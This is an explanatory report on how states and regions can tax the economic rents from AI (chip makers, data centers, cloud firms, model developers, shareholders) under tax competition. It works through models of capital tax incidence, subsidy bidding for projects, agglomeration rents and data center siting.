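# Taxing the Gains from AI in States and Regions under Tax Competition

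## AI rents and the powers of a state to tax them

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence, along with their suppliers, employees and investors, pay taxes to several levels of government. National governments tax their profits and incomes. Subnational governments (states, provinces, counties and cities) often do too, and they also tax the land, buildings, machines and electricity that the industry uses. AI has brought some of these taxpayers unusually high profits and incomes, and a state that hosts them, or whose residents buy from them, may want a share to spend on its own population. Taxing them is difficult because a company or a wealthy person can leave a state more easily than a country. Governments therefore set taxes and tax breaks to attract investment, residents or profits from one another, which economists call tax competition.

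### Rent and the normal return

Investors put money into a project only if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere at similar risk. That minimum is the normal return. Economists call income above it economic rent, which need not involve a lease. Workers can earn rent too. An engineer's rent is the part of her pay above the least she would accept to keep doing the same job.

*Key Issues in Taxing Profit* (Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that applies easily to computing equipment. A company spends $100 million on machines that will be worthless after a year, and its investors require a return of 10 percent. The project has to bring in $110 million to be worth doing. Anything above that is rent, so if the project brings in $120 million, the rent is $10 million.

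Suppose a government charges 20 percent on revenue minus the cost of the machines. The project with $110 million in revenue owes $2 million, so its return drops to 8 percent and the investors take their money elsewhere. If the company may also deduct the $10 million its investors require, that project owes nothing and goes ahead. The project with $120 million in revenue then owes 20 percent of its $10 million rent, or $2 million, and keeps $8 million. A cash-flow tax has the same result. For the project with $120 million in revenue, the government pays a fifth of the cost at the start ($20 million) and takes a fifth of the revenue at the end ($24 million). The company puts in $80 million, needs $88 million back and gets $96 million, which leaves it $8 million of rent.

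Economists like taxes on rent because they give a company no reason to change what it does. The prices, wages and output that produce the largest rent before tax also produce the largest rent after it, so the company cannot gain by charging customers more or paying workers less. The tax therefore falls on the owners, who tend to be better off than the average person. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect taxes on rent to matter more as the share of income going to labor falls. They list unimproved land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits among the likely sources of rent in an AI economy.

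### Location rent

All of this assumes that the company has no other site to choose. Suppose a neighboring state that does not tax the project has a second site, where the same machines would bring in $116 million. The rent there would be $6 million, which is $4 million less than at the first site. That $4 million is the first site's location rent, the extra profit the project earns there compared with its next best site.

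Acting alone, the first state can tax the project's $10 million rent at up to 40 percent, or $4 million, without losing the project. At 50 percent, the company would move because it would keep $5 million by staying and $6 million by crossing the border. If the neighbor also taxed at 50 percent, the company would keep only $3 million by moving, so it would stay. If the neighbor instead offered a $3 million subsidy, the first state could take no more than $1 million.

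Location rent can come from minerals in the ground, from a cluster of skilled workers such as Silicon Valley, or from weak competition where a company makes its sales, which lets it keep prices high. Devereux and colleagues caution that a manufacturer may profit from moving to a low-wage country, but if twenty countries offer the same wage, none of them has a location rent to tax. The same is true of AI sites that need flat land and cheap power, if a dozen states can supply both. Other rents are not tied to any place. For example, a company that invents a cheaper production process can use it anywhere.

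### Who earns rent from AI

Nvidia, headquartered in Santa Clara, California, sells most of the graphics processors used for AI, according to Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia made $65.3 billion of net income on revenue of $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, so part of it repays years of research and is not rent, but a margin this large still suggests scarcity and market power. Customers around the world pay this margin to Nvidia, which returned $28.1 billion that quarter to shareholders around the world through dividends and share purchases. A state where many of Nvidia's chips are installed can therefore tax the chips, but most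 of the profit on them has gone elsewhere.

The chips go into data centers. Cloud and AI companies build very large ones, called hyperscale data centers, for their own workloads, while owners of colocation data centers lease space to other companies. Neither kind is especially hard to copy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model to test which taxes reach the gains from AI. It assumes that competition drives down the return on computing equipment, since anyone can rent broadly similar chips. A data center earns economic rent only if its site has something that others lack, such as a grid connection that is ready while rivals wait for theirs.

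A finished data center produces income that looks like rent. The owner has already spent the money, so a new tax cannot undo the investment, but the state would partly be taxing the normal return on that money. Economists call such income quasi-rent. Devereux and colleagues point out that future investors who expect this treatment may never build. Wossnig puts the useful life of the most advanced chips at roughly two to three years, against 15 to 30 years for the building around them, so the next investment decision in AI comes soon.

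Landowners and power suppliers may capture the extra profit from a good site before the data center's owner does. If a project earns $4 million more on one parcel than anywhere else, the landowner can raise the price by nearly that much and still find a buyer. A power company with spare capacity could do the same, unless regulators fix its rates. This rent arises in the state where the site is, though the landowner may live in another state and spend it there.

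Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, benefit from scale and from customers who find it hard to leave. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the reasons customers stay: moving petabytes of data between providers is slow and expensive, they have spent years building their systems around one provider, and security authorizations for government work take years to get. These advantages don't depend on which state the servers are in.

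AI developers' scarce assets are the trained model and the brand. Wossnig describes the developer's rent as a markup over the cost of running the model, and regards it as highly mobile. A British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with an Irish company or the American parent, so the payment leaves Britain and is not subject to ordinary British corporate tax. A US state is in a similar position when its residents subscribe to a model from a company based elsewhere, unless its taxes depend on where customers are.

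Much of the developers' rent is still only expected. Anthropic had operating losses of more than $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Yet funding rounds in the spring of 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Peterson calculates that to justify those valuations, the two companies would need combined annual revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion after ten years, depending on the profit margin and the return investors demand.

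Shareholders and employees with stock can therefore grow rich from AI rents before a company reports any profit. Devereux and colleagues make the same point about an oil company that finds a new well. Its share price jumps at once, and the gain goes to whoever holds the shares that day. A state that taxes only corporate profit would collect little from a company at that stage, but one that taxes its residents' stock pay, as California does, could collect a good deal. Few people share in these gains. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient of stock ownership in the United States is above 0.9, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. They add that ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated.

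Businesses that use AI can also earn rent from it. Peterson notes that whoever controls the factories or distribution networks needed to sell an invention may take the profit ahead of the inventor. Confidential data can give a business the same advantage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) observes that organizations in health care and law hold specialized data that general models lack, but usually cannot afford to build their own models. Consumers gain whenever a service is worth more to them than they pay for it. No company's accounts record that gain, so a state can tax only what consumers spend.

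### When developers compete

How much rent developers keep depends on how hard they compete. Growiec and colleagues expect a few winners, because training a leading model is very expensive while copying it onto more hardware is almost instantaneous. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues instead that running models is becoming a commodity business and that "value does not reside in models." Wossnig also expects concentration, but concedes that the size of the rent depends on it and interprets the developers' valuations as a bet that it will happen.

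If several models are nearly as good as each other, a developer that charges far above cost loses its customers. Prices fall, and the rent turns into lower bills for the businesses and households that use AI. Businesses that face strong competition then pass the saving on to their customers. This may be better for residents than a tax, but it leaves the state less rent to tax in developers' profits, share prices and stock pay, and spreads the gain so thinly that no tax on rent could collect it.

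### Three places to charge a tax

An origin-based tax applies where production happens, like a tax on servers or on electricity at the data center. A residence-based tax applies where the earner or owner lives. A destination-based tax applies where the customer is, wherever production happens. Devereux and colleagues also consider the legal home of a parent company, which the company can change, and note that essentially the same issues arise among US states as among countries. A state corporate income tax is origin-based if the state calculates its share of a company's profit from the company's property and staff in the state, and destination-based if it uses sales to customers there.

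Taxpayers can respond to a tax in more than one way. In *Taxing Corporate Income*, Auerbach, Devereux and Simpson distinguish between a company's choices of where to invest, how much to invest and where to report its profit. A company can leave its servers where they are and still shift profit on paper, for example by having its local subsidiary pay a large license fee to a sister company in a low-tax place.

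Economists use "tax incidence" to mean who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives sales tax as an example. The law puts the tax on the buyer, the seller sends in the money, and either may bear the cost once prices adjust. AI companies can likewise pass a tax on to their customers through higher prices.

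Who bears a tax also matters when a state chooses whether to tax rents where companies produce or where their customers are. *Cash-flow taxes in an international setting* models a company that earns rents from a fixed resource where it produces, from mobile managerial skill, and from a fixed resource where its customers are. Taxing the company's cash flow where it produces (an origin-based tax) distorts production and consumption, but part of the tax falls on owners who may live elsewhere. Taxing it where the customers are (a destination-based tax) causes no distortion, but the tax falls entirely on residents. A state that wants outsiders to pay may therefore have to accept some loss of investment.

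Link by link, these are the main taxes open to a state and the ways around them:

| Link | Possible source of rent | Subnational tax | Place of taxation | What could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Scarcity, market power | Corporate income tax | Origin or destination | Paper profits |
| Data center owner | A good site | Property tax on buildings and equipment; sales tax on servers | Origin | Machines, especially the next ones |
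| Landowner | A scarce parcel | Property tax on land value | Origin | Nothing |
| Power supplier | Spare capacity, grid access | Electricity tax | Origin | Machines that use the power |
| Cloud company | Scale, customers who cannot easily leave | Corporate income tax | Origin or destination | Paper profits; machines |
| Model developer | The trained model, the brand | Corporate income tax | Origin or destination | Paper profits |
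| | | Tax on sales to local users | Destination | Nothing, unless users leave |
| Employees and shareholders | Scarce skills, rising share prices | Taxes on income, capital gains or wealth | Residence | People |
| Business users | Distribution networks, confidential data | Corporate income tax | Origin or destination | Paper profits |
| | | Sales tax on AI services | Destination | Little, except purchases booked at offices elsewhere |
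| Consumers | None; they gain through low prices | Sales tax on subscriptions | Destination | Nothing, unless they leave |

A tax that people cannot escape by moving does not necessarily fall on rent. Sales tax on a chatbot subscription is hard to avoid, but if competition has pushed the price down to cost, the subscriber pays all of the tax and the developer's shareholders pay none. A land tax does fall on rent, but it reaches only the part of AI's gains that landowners have captured.

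*Economic Theory of the Optimal Taxation of Multinational Profit* argues that because parent companies and production can both move, an efficient tax on profit needs a relatively immobile base. Such a base is harder to find for a state than for a country, because a company moving from Virginia to Ohio faces no new currency, customs border or visa requirements. How much a state can collect on its own therefore depends on which AI rents stay there when it taxes them and other states do not.

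## Why taxes on mobile capital fall back on local residents

Economists who study tax competition usually start with the hardest case for a state. They assume that investors can put their money anywhere in the country, that every state offers the same return after tax, and that no single state is big enough to change that return. Under these assumptions, a state's tax on machines and buildings falls entirely on the people who own land or work there, not on the investors.

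### The standard model

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, model a country of many identical jurisdictions, each with a fixed amount of land. The country also has a fixed stock of capital, such as buildings and machines, which its owners can move freely between jurisdictions. Residents do not move. They own the land where they live and an equal share of the nation's capital, wherever it is. Local governments pay for public services with a tax on each unit of capital and a head tax (a fixed sum per resident), but they cannot choose the size of the head tax.

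*A theory of interregional tax competition* (Wilson, 1986) presents a more elaborate model in which local governments also compete for capital by holding down property taxes and spending. Wilson's later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, restates the simpler model with labor instead of land as the immobile factor, so that wages fall rather than land rents.

Both versions rest on one condition:

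f′(k) = r + t

Here k is the capital invested in the state and f′(k) is its marginal product, meaning the extra output per year from the last dollar invested. The return investors can get elsewhere is r, and the local tax rate is t. A company gains by investing another dollar if the marginal product is higher than r + t, and investors pull money out if it is lower. When the state raises t, investors still require r after tax, because they can get it elsewhere. The marginal product therefore has to rise to cover the tax, which happens only if there is less capital in the state. With less equipment per worker and per acre, each produces less, so wages and land rents fall.

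### A worked example

Suppose the marginal product of capital in a state is 15 percent minus 1 percentage point for every $1 billion invested, because investors use the best opportunities first. They can earn 5 percent elsewhere. With no tax, they invest $10 billion, the point at which the marginal product falls to 5 percent. That capital produces an average of 10 percent a year, so annual output is $1 billion. Investors receive $500 million of it, and local workers and the owners of local land receive the other $500 million.

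Now suppose the state taxes capital at 2 percent a year. Investors need a 7 percent return before tax, so they invest only $8 billion. Output falls to $880 million. Investors still get their 5 percent, or $400 million, and the state collects $160 million. That leaves $320 million for land and labor, $180 million less than before.

Of that $180 million, $160 million is the tax on the capital that stayed. The other $20 million is what land and labor used to earn from the $2 billion that left. That capital produced 6 percent on average and cost 5 percent, and land and labor received the difference. Even if the state returns all the revenue to its residents, they end up $20 million poorer.

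A 32 percent tax on the income of land and labor would raise the same $160 million. As long as workers can't leave or work less, residents would lose $160 million instead of $180 million. Zodrow and Mieszkowski find, for the same reason, that a jurisdiction free to choose its head tax would not tax capital. Politics often rules out such alternatives. Wilson notes that many people think the poll tax helped drive Margaret Thatcher from office in Britain, and that American property taxes are commonly levied at the same rate on land and the buildings on it.

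Each additional dollar raised from capital also costs local landowners and workers more than the last. At a tax rate of 2 percent, the next dollar of revenue costs them $1.33, because a slightly higher rate drives away some capital that was already being taxed. The state collects the most, $250 million, at a rate of 5 percent. At that rate, half the capital has left, and landowners and workers have lost $375 million.

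### One state's loss is another's gain

The $2 billion that left the state went to other states, which can tax it. Economists call the effect of one government's tax decision on other governments' revenue a fiscal externality. The state that sets the tax has no reason to take the other states' gain into account.

Suppose the country has fifty states like the one in the example, and all of them charge 2 percent. Investors can't earn a higher return by moving their capital to another state, so each state keeps its $10 billion. The return after tax falls from 5 percent to 3 percent everywhere. Each state collects $200 million, and land and labor earn as much as they did with no tax. The tax therefore falls entirely on the owners of capital, whereas it fell on local residents when only one state charged it.

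| Tax on capital | Capital in the state | Revenue | Income of land and labor | Investors' return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $0 | $500 million | 5% |
| 2% in this state only | $8 billion | $160 million | $320 million | 5% |
| 5% in this state only | $5 billion | $250 million | $125 million | 5% |
| 2% in every state | $10 billion | $200 million | $500 million | 3% |

If one of the fifty states then raises its rate to 3 percent, about $1 billion of capital leaves. The state collects $70 million more, but its land and labor lose $95 million, so its residents are $25 million worse off. The other states collect about $20 million on the capital that arrives, so the country as a whole loses only about $5 million. But the state making the decision faces the full $25 million loss.

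This is why all the states together may tax too little. When every state taxes at 2 percent, a state acting alone expects the next dollar of revenue to cost its residents $1.25. If all fifty raised the tax together, it would cost $1. A program worth $1.10 for each dollar spent would therefore benefit residents if all the states acted together, but would leave a state's residents worse off if it acted alone. The economist Wallace Oates predicted this outcome in 1972, in a passage that Wilson quotes. He expected officials to hold back most on programs with no direct benefit to local business. Cash payments to households would be an example.

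The result for fifty states depends on the national stock of capital staying the same. If investors can build abroad, or if people save less when the return falls, a tax charged in every state will also reduce that stock, and landowners and workers will bear part of the tax. Wilson concludes that a variable supply of savings makes tax competition less damaging, because less of the capital leaving one state turns up in another, but does not end it.

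How much capital a tax drives out also depends on what the state buys with the revenue. In a second version of their model, Zodrow and Mieszkowski have governments spend it on services that make capital more productive. A new road or power line gives investors a reason to stay, so a given tax drives out less capital. But they assume that a dollar of such spending adds less than a dollar to what capital produces, so some investors still leave. When governments rely entirely on the capital tax, they provide too few of these services as well.

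### Large and small states

A large state loses a smaller share of its capital than a small state does when it charges the same tax. The large state drives out enough capital to lower the return everywhere, which makes moving less attractive. *Taxes in Cities* (Brülhart, Bucovetsky and Schmidheiny, 2014) gives a formula for the case where the marginal product of capital falls in a straight line, as in the example. Capital per resident depends on the gap between a jurisdiction's own tax rate and the average rate across all jurisdictions. If a tiny state charges 2 percent while others charge nothing, it is 2 points above the average and loses $2 billion of every $10 billion. If a state with half the country's population does the same, it raises the average to 1 percent, so it is only 1 point above the average and loses $1 billion of every $10 billion.

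Sam Bucovetsky and Wilson each showed in 1991 that in such a model the smaller of two regions chooses the lower tax. Wilson explains that the small region also ends up with more capital per worker and higher wages. If it is small enough, its residents are better off than they would be without tax competition. Kanbur and Keen's *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (1993) studies two countries of different sizes whose residents can shop across the border. The smaller country loses if both adopt any common rate between the two they had chosen, but both gain from a minimum rate in that range. Brülhart and colleagues report that in the standard model, tax rates fall as a city is divided among more governments.

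The evidence on size is much less clear-cut than the theory. Brülhart and colleagues collected seven studies that estimate how population affects local taxes or spending. Larger places had higher tax rates in the Netherlands and the German state of Baden-Württemberg, but lower ones in Sweden and the province of Milan. The other three studies found a mixed relationship, a nonlinear one, or none.

Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025), in *Sensitivity versus size*, explain why the smallest jurisdiction does not always have the most to gain from cutting its tax. When there are only two jurisdictions, every shopper or dollar that one loses goes to the other, so a tax cut attracts the same amount to either, and the smaller one gains more relative to its size. With three or more, the gain depends on how many taxpayers are close to moving. Massachusetts has more people than Connecticut or Rhode Island,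 but many people live near its borders with both, while the border between the two smaller states is mostly farmland. Massachusetts therefore has the most shoppers to gain by cutting its sales tax. The authors also found that American counties with the highest sales tax among their neighbors were the most populous in only 16 percent of cases.

The same argument applies to capital if some companies can move more cheaply than others. A big state with many data center projects that could cheaply go elsewhere may have less room to tax than a small state whose projects could not.

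### Bidding for a single project

In the standard model, capital comes in tiny pieces, all taxed at the same rate. But a hyperscale data center is one large project, and the company behind it can ask several states for offers before it chooses. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, treats such contests as an English auction, in which states raise their offers until only one is left. The company picks the state where its profit plus the subsidy is highest, so the largest subsidy does not always win.

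Suppose a company would earn $100 million in state A and $90 million in state B. A's government thinks the project is worth $60 million to the state, and B's thinks it is worth $50 million. B will bid up to $50 million, which would give the company $140 million in total. A has to match that total, so it pays $40 million. The winning subsidy is the runner-up's bid plus the difference between the company's profit at the runner-up's site and its profit at the winner's:

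$50 million + ($90 million − $100 million) = $40 million

A keeps $20 million of the $60 million the project is worth to it. Half of that comes from A's better site and half from A valuing the project more than B does. If B had valued the project at $70 million, A would have had to pay the full $60 million. If the two sites were equally profitable and both states valued the project at $50 million, the winner would pay $50 million and gain nothing. A state can therefore count on a project's location rent only when the runner-up has little to gain from winning.

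To measure this, Slattery needed to know which state came second, and governments rarely publish that. In an earlier draft with the same title, Slattery (2022) describes starting with a database from the policy group Good Jobs First, adding deals from the trade magazine *Site Selection*, and then reading news articles and press releases about each one. For example, when Microchip Technology accepted incentives to expand in Gresham, Oregon, an article in the magazine reported that it had passed over Puyallup, Washington. The final dataset has 387 deals from 2002 to 2017, each worth more than $5 million and with a known American runner-up. The average company promised about 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, or roughly $107,000 per job.

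Slattery next estimated what companies will pay for a better location. Suppose two identical car plants both have South Carolina as the runner-up, and one goes to Alabama for $100 million and the other to Ohio for $140 million. The $40 million difference is how much more the company values Alabama. Comparing many such deals gives a price for each feature of a state. For example, a state with a corporate tax rate one percentage point higher has to offer an extra $11 million in subsidy to attract an average manufacturer. Slattery used these prices to estimate how much each project was worth to the states bidding for it, and then to simulate what would have happened if nobody had offered subsidies.

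Without subsidies, about half the companies would have chosen the same state, and the other half would have gone elsewhere. *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's Microeconomic Insights summary of the published study, puts the gain from subsidy competition at 4.3 percent of total welfare, meaning company profits plus the value of the projects to the states. The gain comes from projects going to states that value them more, and it shrinks to 1.2 percent after subtracting what companies pay consultants to find sites and negotiate. The states paid more than $40 billion and got about $13 billion in extra value, so as a group they would have done better without subsidies.

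If anything, the study overstates the benefits of subsidies. Slattery assumes that each state knows what a project will be worth to it, and under that assumption an auction cannot reduce total welfare. If states overestimate that value even slightly, the gain disappears. Governors facing re-election were also willing to pay more for a manufacturer than governors who could not run again, which suggests that some of the value they saw was political.

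Other research that Slattery reviews finds that companies respond less to incentives. Evan Mast studied counties in New York State and concluded that ending tax breaks would hardly change where companies locate, although his study covered smaller companies with fewer places to choose from. If companies do respond less, even more of the incentive money goes to those that would have chosen the same place without it.

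It is less clear how well these numbers apply to AI, because the deals end in 2017 and more than half went to manufacturers. Data centers need a lot of equipment and few staff, so they are more like the chemical and mining projects in the sample, where states paid far more per job than average. But the formula for the winning bid does not depend on jobs. If several states can offer a data center similar land and power, and value it about equally, the company will collect most of that value.

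### The case for tax competition

Many economists think competition between governments does more good than harm. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, compares a household choosing a town to a shopper choosing a product. Towns with better schools charge higher taxes, and people move to the town whose combination suits them. If there are enough towns, and people can move freely and know what each one offers, local governments learn what residents want from where people move, in a way that a national government could not.

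Later economists extended Tiebout's idea to companies. As Wilson describes it, each company pays a tax equal to the cost of the public services it uses, and competition keeps governments from charging more. A data center would pay for its share of roads, water and fire protection. This would be efficient, and residents would not subsidize the company, but the state would collect none of the rent from AI. Someone who thinks the gains from AI should be shared could accept Tiebout's argument and still want a different tax.

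The argument also depends on which taxes communities use. In *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011) built a model of a metropolitan area with several communities and fitted it to realistic conditions. Local control was efficient in the model when communities used head taxes, but property taxes led to large losses. Stiglitz, in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, similarly concludes from theory alone that competition among communities is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions.

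Oates warned that tax competition could leave public services short of money, but he also made a well-known argument for local control of taxes. People in different places want different things, and a central government tends to treat them alike. According to Brülhart and colleagues, local control is better when preferences differ a lot from place to place, and worse when one government's decisions have large effects on its neighbors. Those effects are likely to be large for a tax on servers, because a company can use servers in one state to serve customers in another.

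Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, distrust governments more than Tiebout or Oates did. They imagine a government that seeks as much revenue as possible, which they call Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's book. Dividing power among many governments restrains Leviathan, because people and capital can leave. In the worked example, such a government would charge 5 percent, since a higher rate would bring in less revenue. It would charge more if the capital could not leave.

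Brennan and Buchanan's argument has merit if officials would waste the money. The standard model assumes that officials spend it as residents wish. But the threat of losing investors creates pressure to cut all spending that investors do not value, both waste and programs that help residents. A state that wants to send AI revenue directly to its people will face this pressure even if its officials are honest. Their argument is therefore stronger against a state that would spend the revenue on itself than against one that has committed to pay it out.

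### When a state can keep some of the rent

A state can do better than the standard model predicts if one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

The most important assumption is that residents own everything that cannot move. In the example, land and labor lose $180 million and the state gains $160 million, so residents come out ahead if outsiders bear more than a ninth of the loss. Wilson calls this tax exporting, and doubts that outsiders own enough land for it to offset tax competition in general. A data center company that bought its site cheaply may be an exception, because the extra profit from a good site then goes to the company and its shareholders, most of whom live elsewhere. If a local landowner charges the full value of the site, the tax falls on a resident.

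Another assumption is that capital can leave at once. If the state introduces its 2 percent tax after investors have spent the $10 billion, it first collects $200 million a year from the owners' quasi-rent. As equipment wears out and investors don't replace all of it, capital falls to $8 billion, annual revenue falls to $160 million, and the cost shifts to land and labor. With AI chips, much of this shift could happen within a few years.

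The model also assumes other states do not react. If they raise their taxes too, investors have less reason to leave. If they respond with subsidies, the taxing state may lose even projects whose investors prefer its sites. A very large state has some protection because it can lower the return investors get elsewhere, but only if moving is expensive for enough of its own taxpayers.

Finally, investors in the model earn no more than r, so they have no rent to tax. But a project that earns a location rent can pay a tax up to the amount of that rent and stay. Companies that cluster together sometimes earn such rents, known as agglomeration rents.

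## What ties AI computing to a place

In the standard model, every increase in a tax on capital drives some capital out. But a project with a location rent stays until the tax exceeds that rent, and then the whole project leaves. Suppose a $1 billion data center would earn 9 percent a year at one site and 5 percent, the normal return, at the best site in any other state. If the other state doesn't tax the data center, the first state can tax it up to $40 million a year, or 4 percent of its value, without losing it.

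A state rarely knows how large this rent is, and it usually has to charge every data center the same rate. If $10 billion of projects had location rents spread evenly from zero to 8 percent a year, still averaging 4 percent, a 2 percent tax would drive away a quarter of the projects and a 4 percent tax would drive away half. The 4 percent rate would raise the most revenue, $200 million a year, but that is only half of the $400 million in total location rents. The state could try to bargain with each company, but the company knows its alternatives better than the state does.

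A county has less room than a state. Its competitors include the county next door, which may have the same power lines and fiber.

### How a cluster creates rent

Companies that gain from being near each other may accept a higher tax to stay together. Baldwin and Krugman (2002) model this in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization* with two regions, north and south. Each region has the same number of workers, who cannot move, while entrepreneurs, who each run one company, can. When a company moves north, its owner spends money there, so the northern market grows. Its goods also become cheaper in the north, because buyers there no longer pay for shipping. Both changes attract more companies. Competition for local customers pushes companies apart, but as shipping gets cheaper, this force weakens faster than the forces that draw them together. Once shipping is cheap enough, all the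 companies end up in one region, the core.

An entrepreneur who left the core alone would lose the benefits of the cluster. Let Ω be her income in the north divided by what she would earn if she moved south alone, allowing for the different cost of living. She stays as long as

(1 − t) × Ω ≥ 1 − t*

where t is the north's tax rate and t* is the south's. If Ω is 1.2 and the south charges 20 percent, the north can charge up to 33 percent (1 − 0.8/1.2).

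But the south might cut its rate to win the whole cluster, so the north has to choose a rate low enough to keep its companies even then. Say the south would charge 20 percent if it had no chance of attracting the companies, but would go as low as 10 percent to get them. The north can then charge at most 25 percent (1 − 0.9/1.2), the highest rate that would keep its companies if the south charged 10 percent. The south gains nothing by undercutting, so it charges 20 percent. Baldwin and Krugman compare the north to a monopolist that keeps its price just low enough to discourage a rival from entering the market.

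The rent first rises and then falls as trade between the regions gets easier. When shipping is very expensive, companies need to produce near their customers in both regions, so a cluster is of little use, and when shipping is free, location makes no difference. The table applies Baldwin and Krugman's formula to an economy where manufactured goods account for 40 percent of spending and sell for twice their production cost, using the rates above for the south.

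| Units a company must ship for one to arrive | Extra income from staying in the core | Highest tax the core can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7% | 16% |
| 1.9 | 20% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 (free shipping) | 0% | 10% |

The core can charge more than the south's 20 percent in only one of these cases, and with free shipping it has to charge much less. Baldwin and Krugman also find that the core has the higher tax only if the benefits of clustering are strong enough. They note that corporate taxes in Europe roughly fit the pattern. The gap in tax rates between richer countries such as Germany and poorer ones such as Portugal widened until the mid-1980s and then narrowed, mostly because the poorer countries raised their taxes. Many other things changed over those years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

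The model also changes the case for tax agreements. A common rate between 20 and 25 percent would hurt both governments, because the north would have to charge less than it wants and the south more than it wants, and no company would move. A minimum rate just under 20 percent would help the north without hurting the south. The south could no longer drop to 10 percent, so the north could raise its rate to nearly 33 percent.

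Data centers fit this model poorly. They have few employees to spend money nearby, and sending their output to another state costs almost nothing, which puts them near the bottom row of the table. AI developers fit better because their engineers can change employers without moving, and the companies benefit from a large pool of skilled workers. If data centers earn a location rent, it probably comes mainly from the site and the equipment around it.

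### Power, fiber and land

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) describes power as the main constraint on where companies build. A hyperscale data center often needs hundreds of megawatts quickly, and if the local substation lacks spare capacity, the company may have to wait for an expensive upgrade. Fiber-optic cables and internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, matter almost as much. Companies also look for cool weather, water, cheap land with room to expand, fast permits, low taxes and a low risk of floods and earthquakes. Northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth and Phoenix have the biggest clusters.

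Many states have land and fiber, but far fewer have a site with hundreds of megawatts available now, and that advantage may be temporary. A data center might earn $60 million a year above its normal return and be able to open two years earlier at one site than anywhere else. If it would close on the same date either way, the head start is worth about $120 million, ignoring interest. Spread over 15 years, that is $8 million a year, which the state could tax without losing the project. But once a competing site has its grid connection, the next company may be able to open just as soon at either one. Local opposition, which Ma notes has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars in projects, can make the remaining approved sites more valuable.

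How long an advantage in power lasts depends partly on whether new power plants follow data centers. Ma studied 3,005 US counties from 2010 to 2024, using data on the floor area of data centers and the capacity of newly opened power plants. Counties with many data centers also tend to be richer and more densely populated, so Ma used double machine learning to account for this. An algorithm separately predicted each county's data center floor area and new power capacity from its population density, income, economic output and location, and the year. Ma then tested whether counties with more floor area than predicted also had more new capacity than predicted.

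A 2.7-fold increase in floor area was associated with only about 3 megawatts more new capacity in the county that year (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 4.5). The estimate fell to 2 megawatts when Ma reduced the influence of extreme cases such as Loudoun County, Virginia, and to 2.2 when Ma used the previous year's floor area. It was 4.8 megawatts in the West and −0.8 in the Northeast. There was no clear effect in the Midwest or in the South, which includes Northern Virginia.

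The estimate of three megawatts is tiny compared with what a hyperscale data center uses, perhaps because much of its power comes from plants in other counties. The estimate jumps three years after a county gets its first data center, about the time it takes to build a large power plant, but the confidence interval includes zero, so the timing is unclear. A bigger problem is that when Ma assigned the opening dates at random as a placebo test, the average estimate was 3.3 megawatts, about the same as the main result. Ma treats the test as a success by comparing the random results with a figure of 508, which matches none of the main estimates. The study is therefore weak evidence that power supply follows data centers, and it does not measure how much more a company would pay for a site with spare power.

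### Distance from users

Training an AI model can take weeks, and no user is waiting for a reply, so the data center can be far from any city. A company that needs a very large amount of power in one place may still have few sites to choose from. But if several remote sites can supply that much power, none of them has much location rent.

Running a finished model only sometimes requires a site close to its users. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach a data center 1,000 kilometers away and come back. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice that delay, but it might matter to a company that uses AI to control machinery or trade securities.

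Even work that needs a quick reply is usually tied to a region rather than a single state. A data center serving Washington, D.C., could be in Virginia, Maryland or Pennsylvania. Nearness to users may therefore create a large location rent for the three states together but very little for any one of them.

### Once the company has built

Owners cannot move a building once it is finished, which tempts a state to raise taxes on it. Suppose a building and its power connection cost $1 billion, have no other use and bring in $120 million a year after running costs. Investors need $100 million a year to get their money back with a normal return. If they could earn that return in another state, this state can set a tax of at most $20 million a year before construction without losing the project. After construction, it could charge $70 million a year, and the company would still keep the building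 open because it would earn $50 million a year, compared with nothing if it closed.

Companies that expect this will not build, so the state is better off if it can make a binding promise to charge $20 million. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem because the policy that is best before the investment is no longer the most tempting one afterward.

This is why companies ask for tax guarantees that last for decades. A contract is harder for a later legislature to undo than an ordinary law, because the US Constitution limits a state's power to impair contracts. But if the site becomes much more valuable, the guarantee prevents the state from collecting a larger share. A state that hopes to attract more data centers has another reason to keep its word, since other companies will see how it treats the first company, but that reason weakens when the building boom ends.

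The company can choose a new location for its servers each time it replaces them. Suppose the $1 billion building lasts 15 years and holds $3 billion of servers, which the company replaces every three years, at the upper end of Wossnig's estimate for the most advanced chips. Of the $16 billion the company spends over the building's life, it commits $4 billion at the start and can spend the other $12 billion elsewhere.

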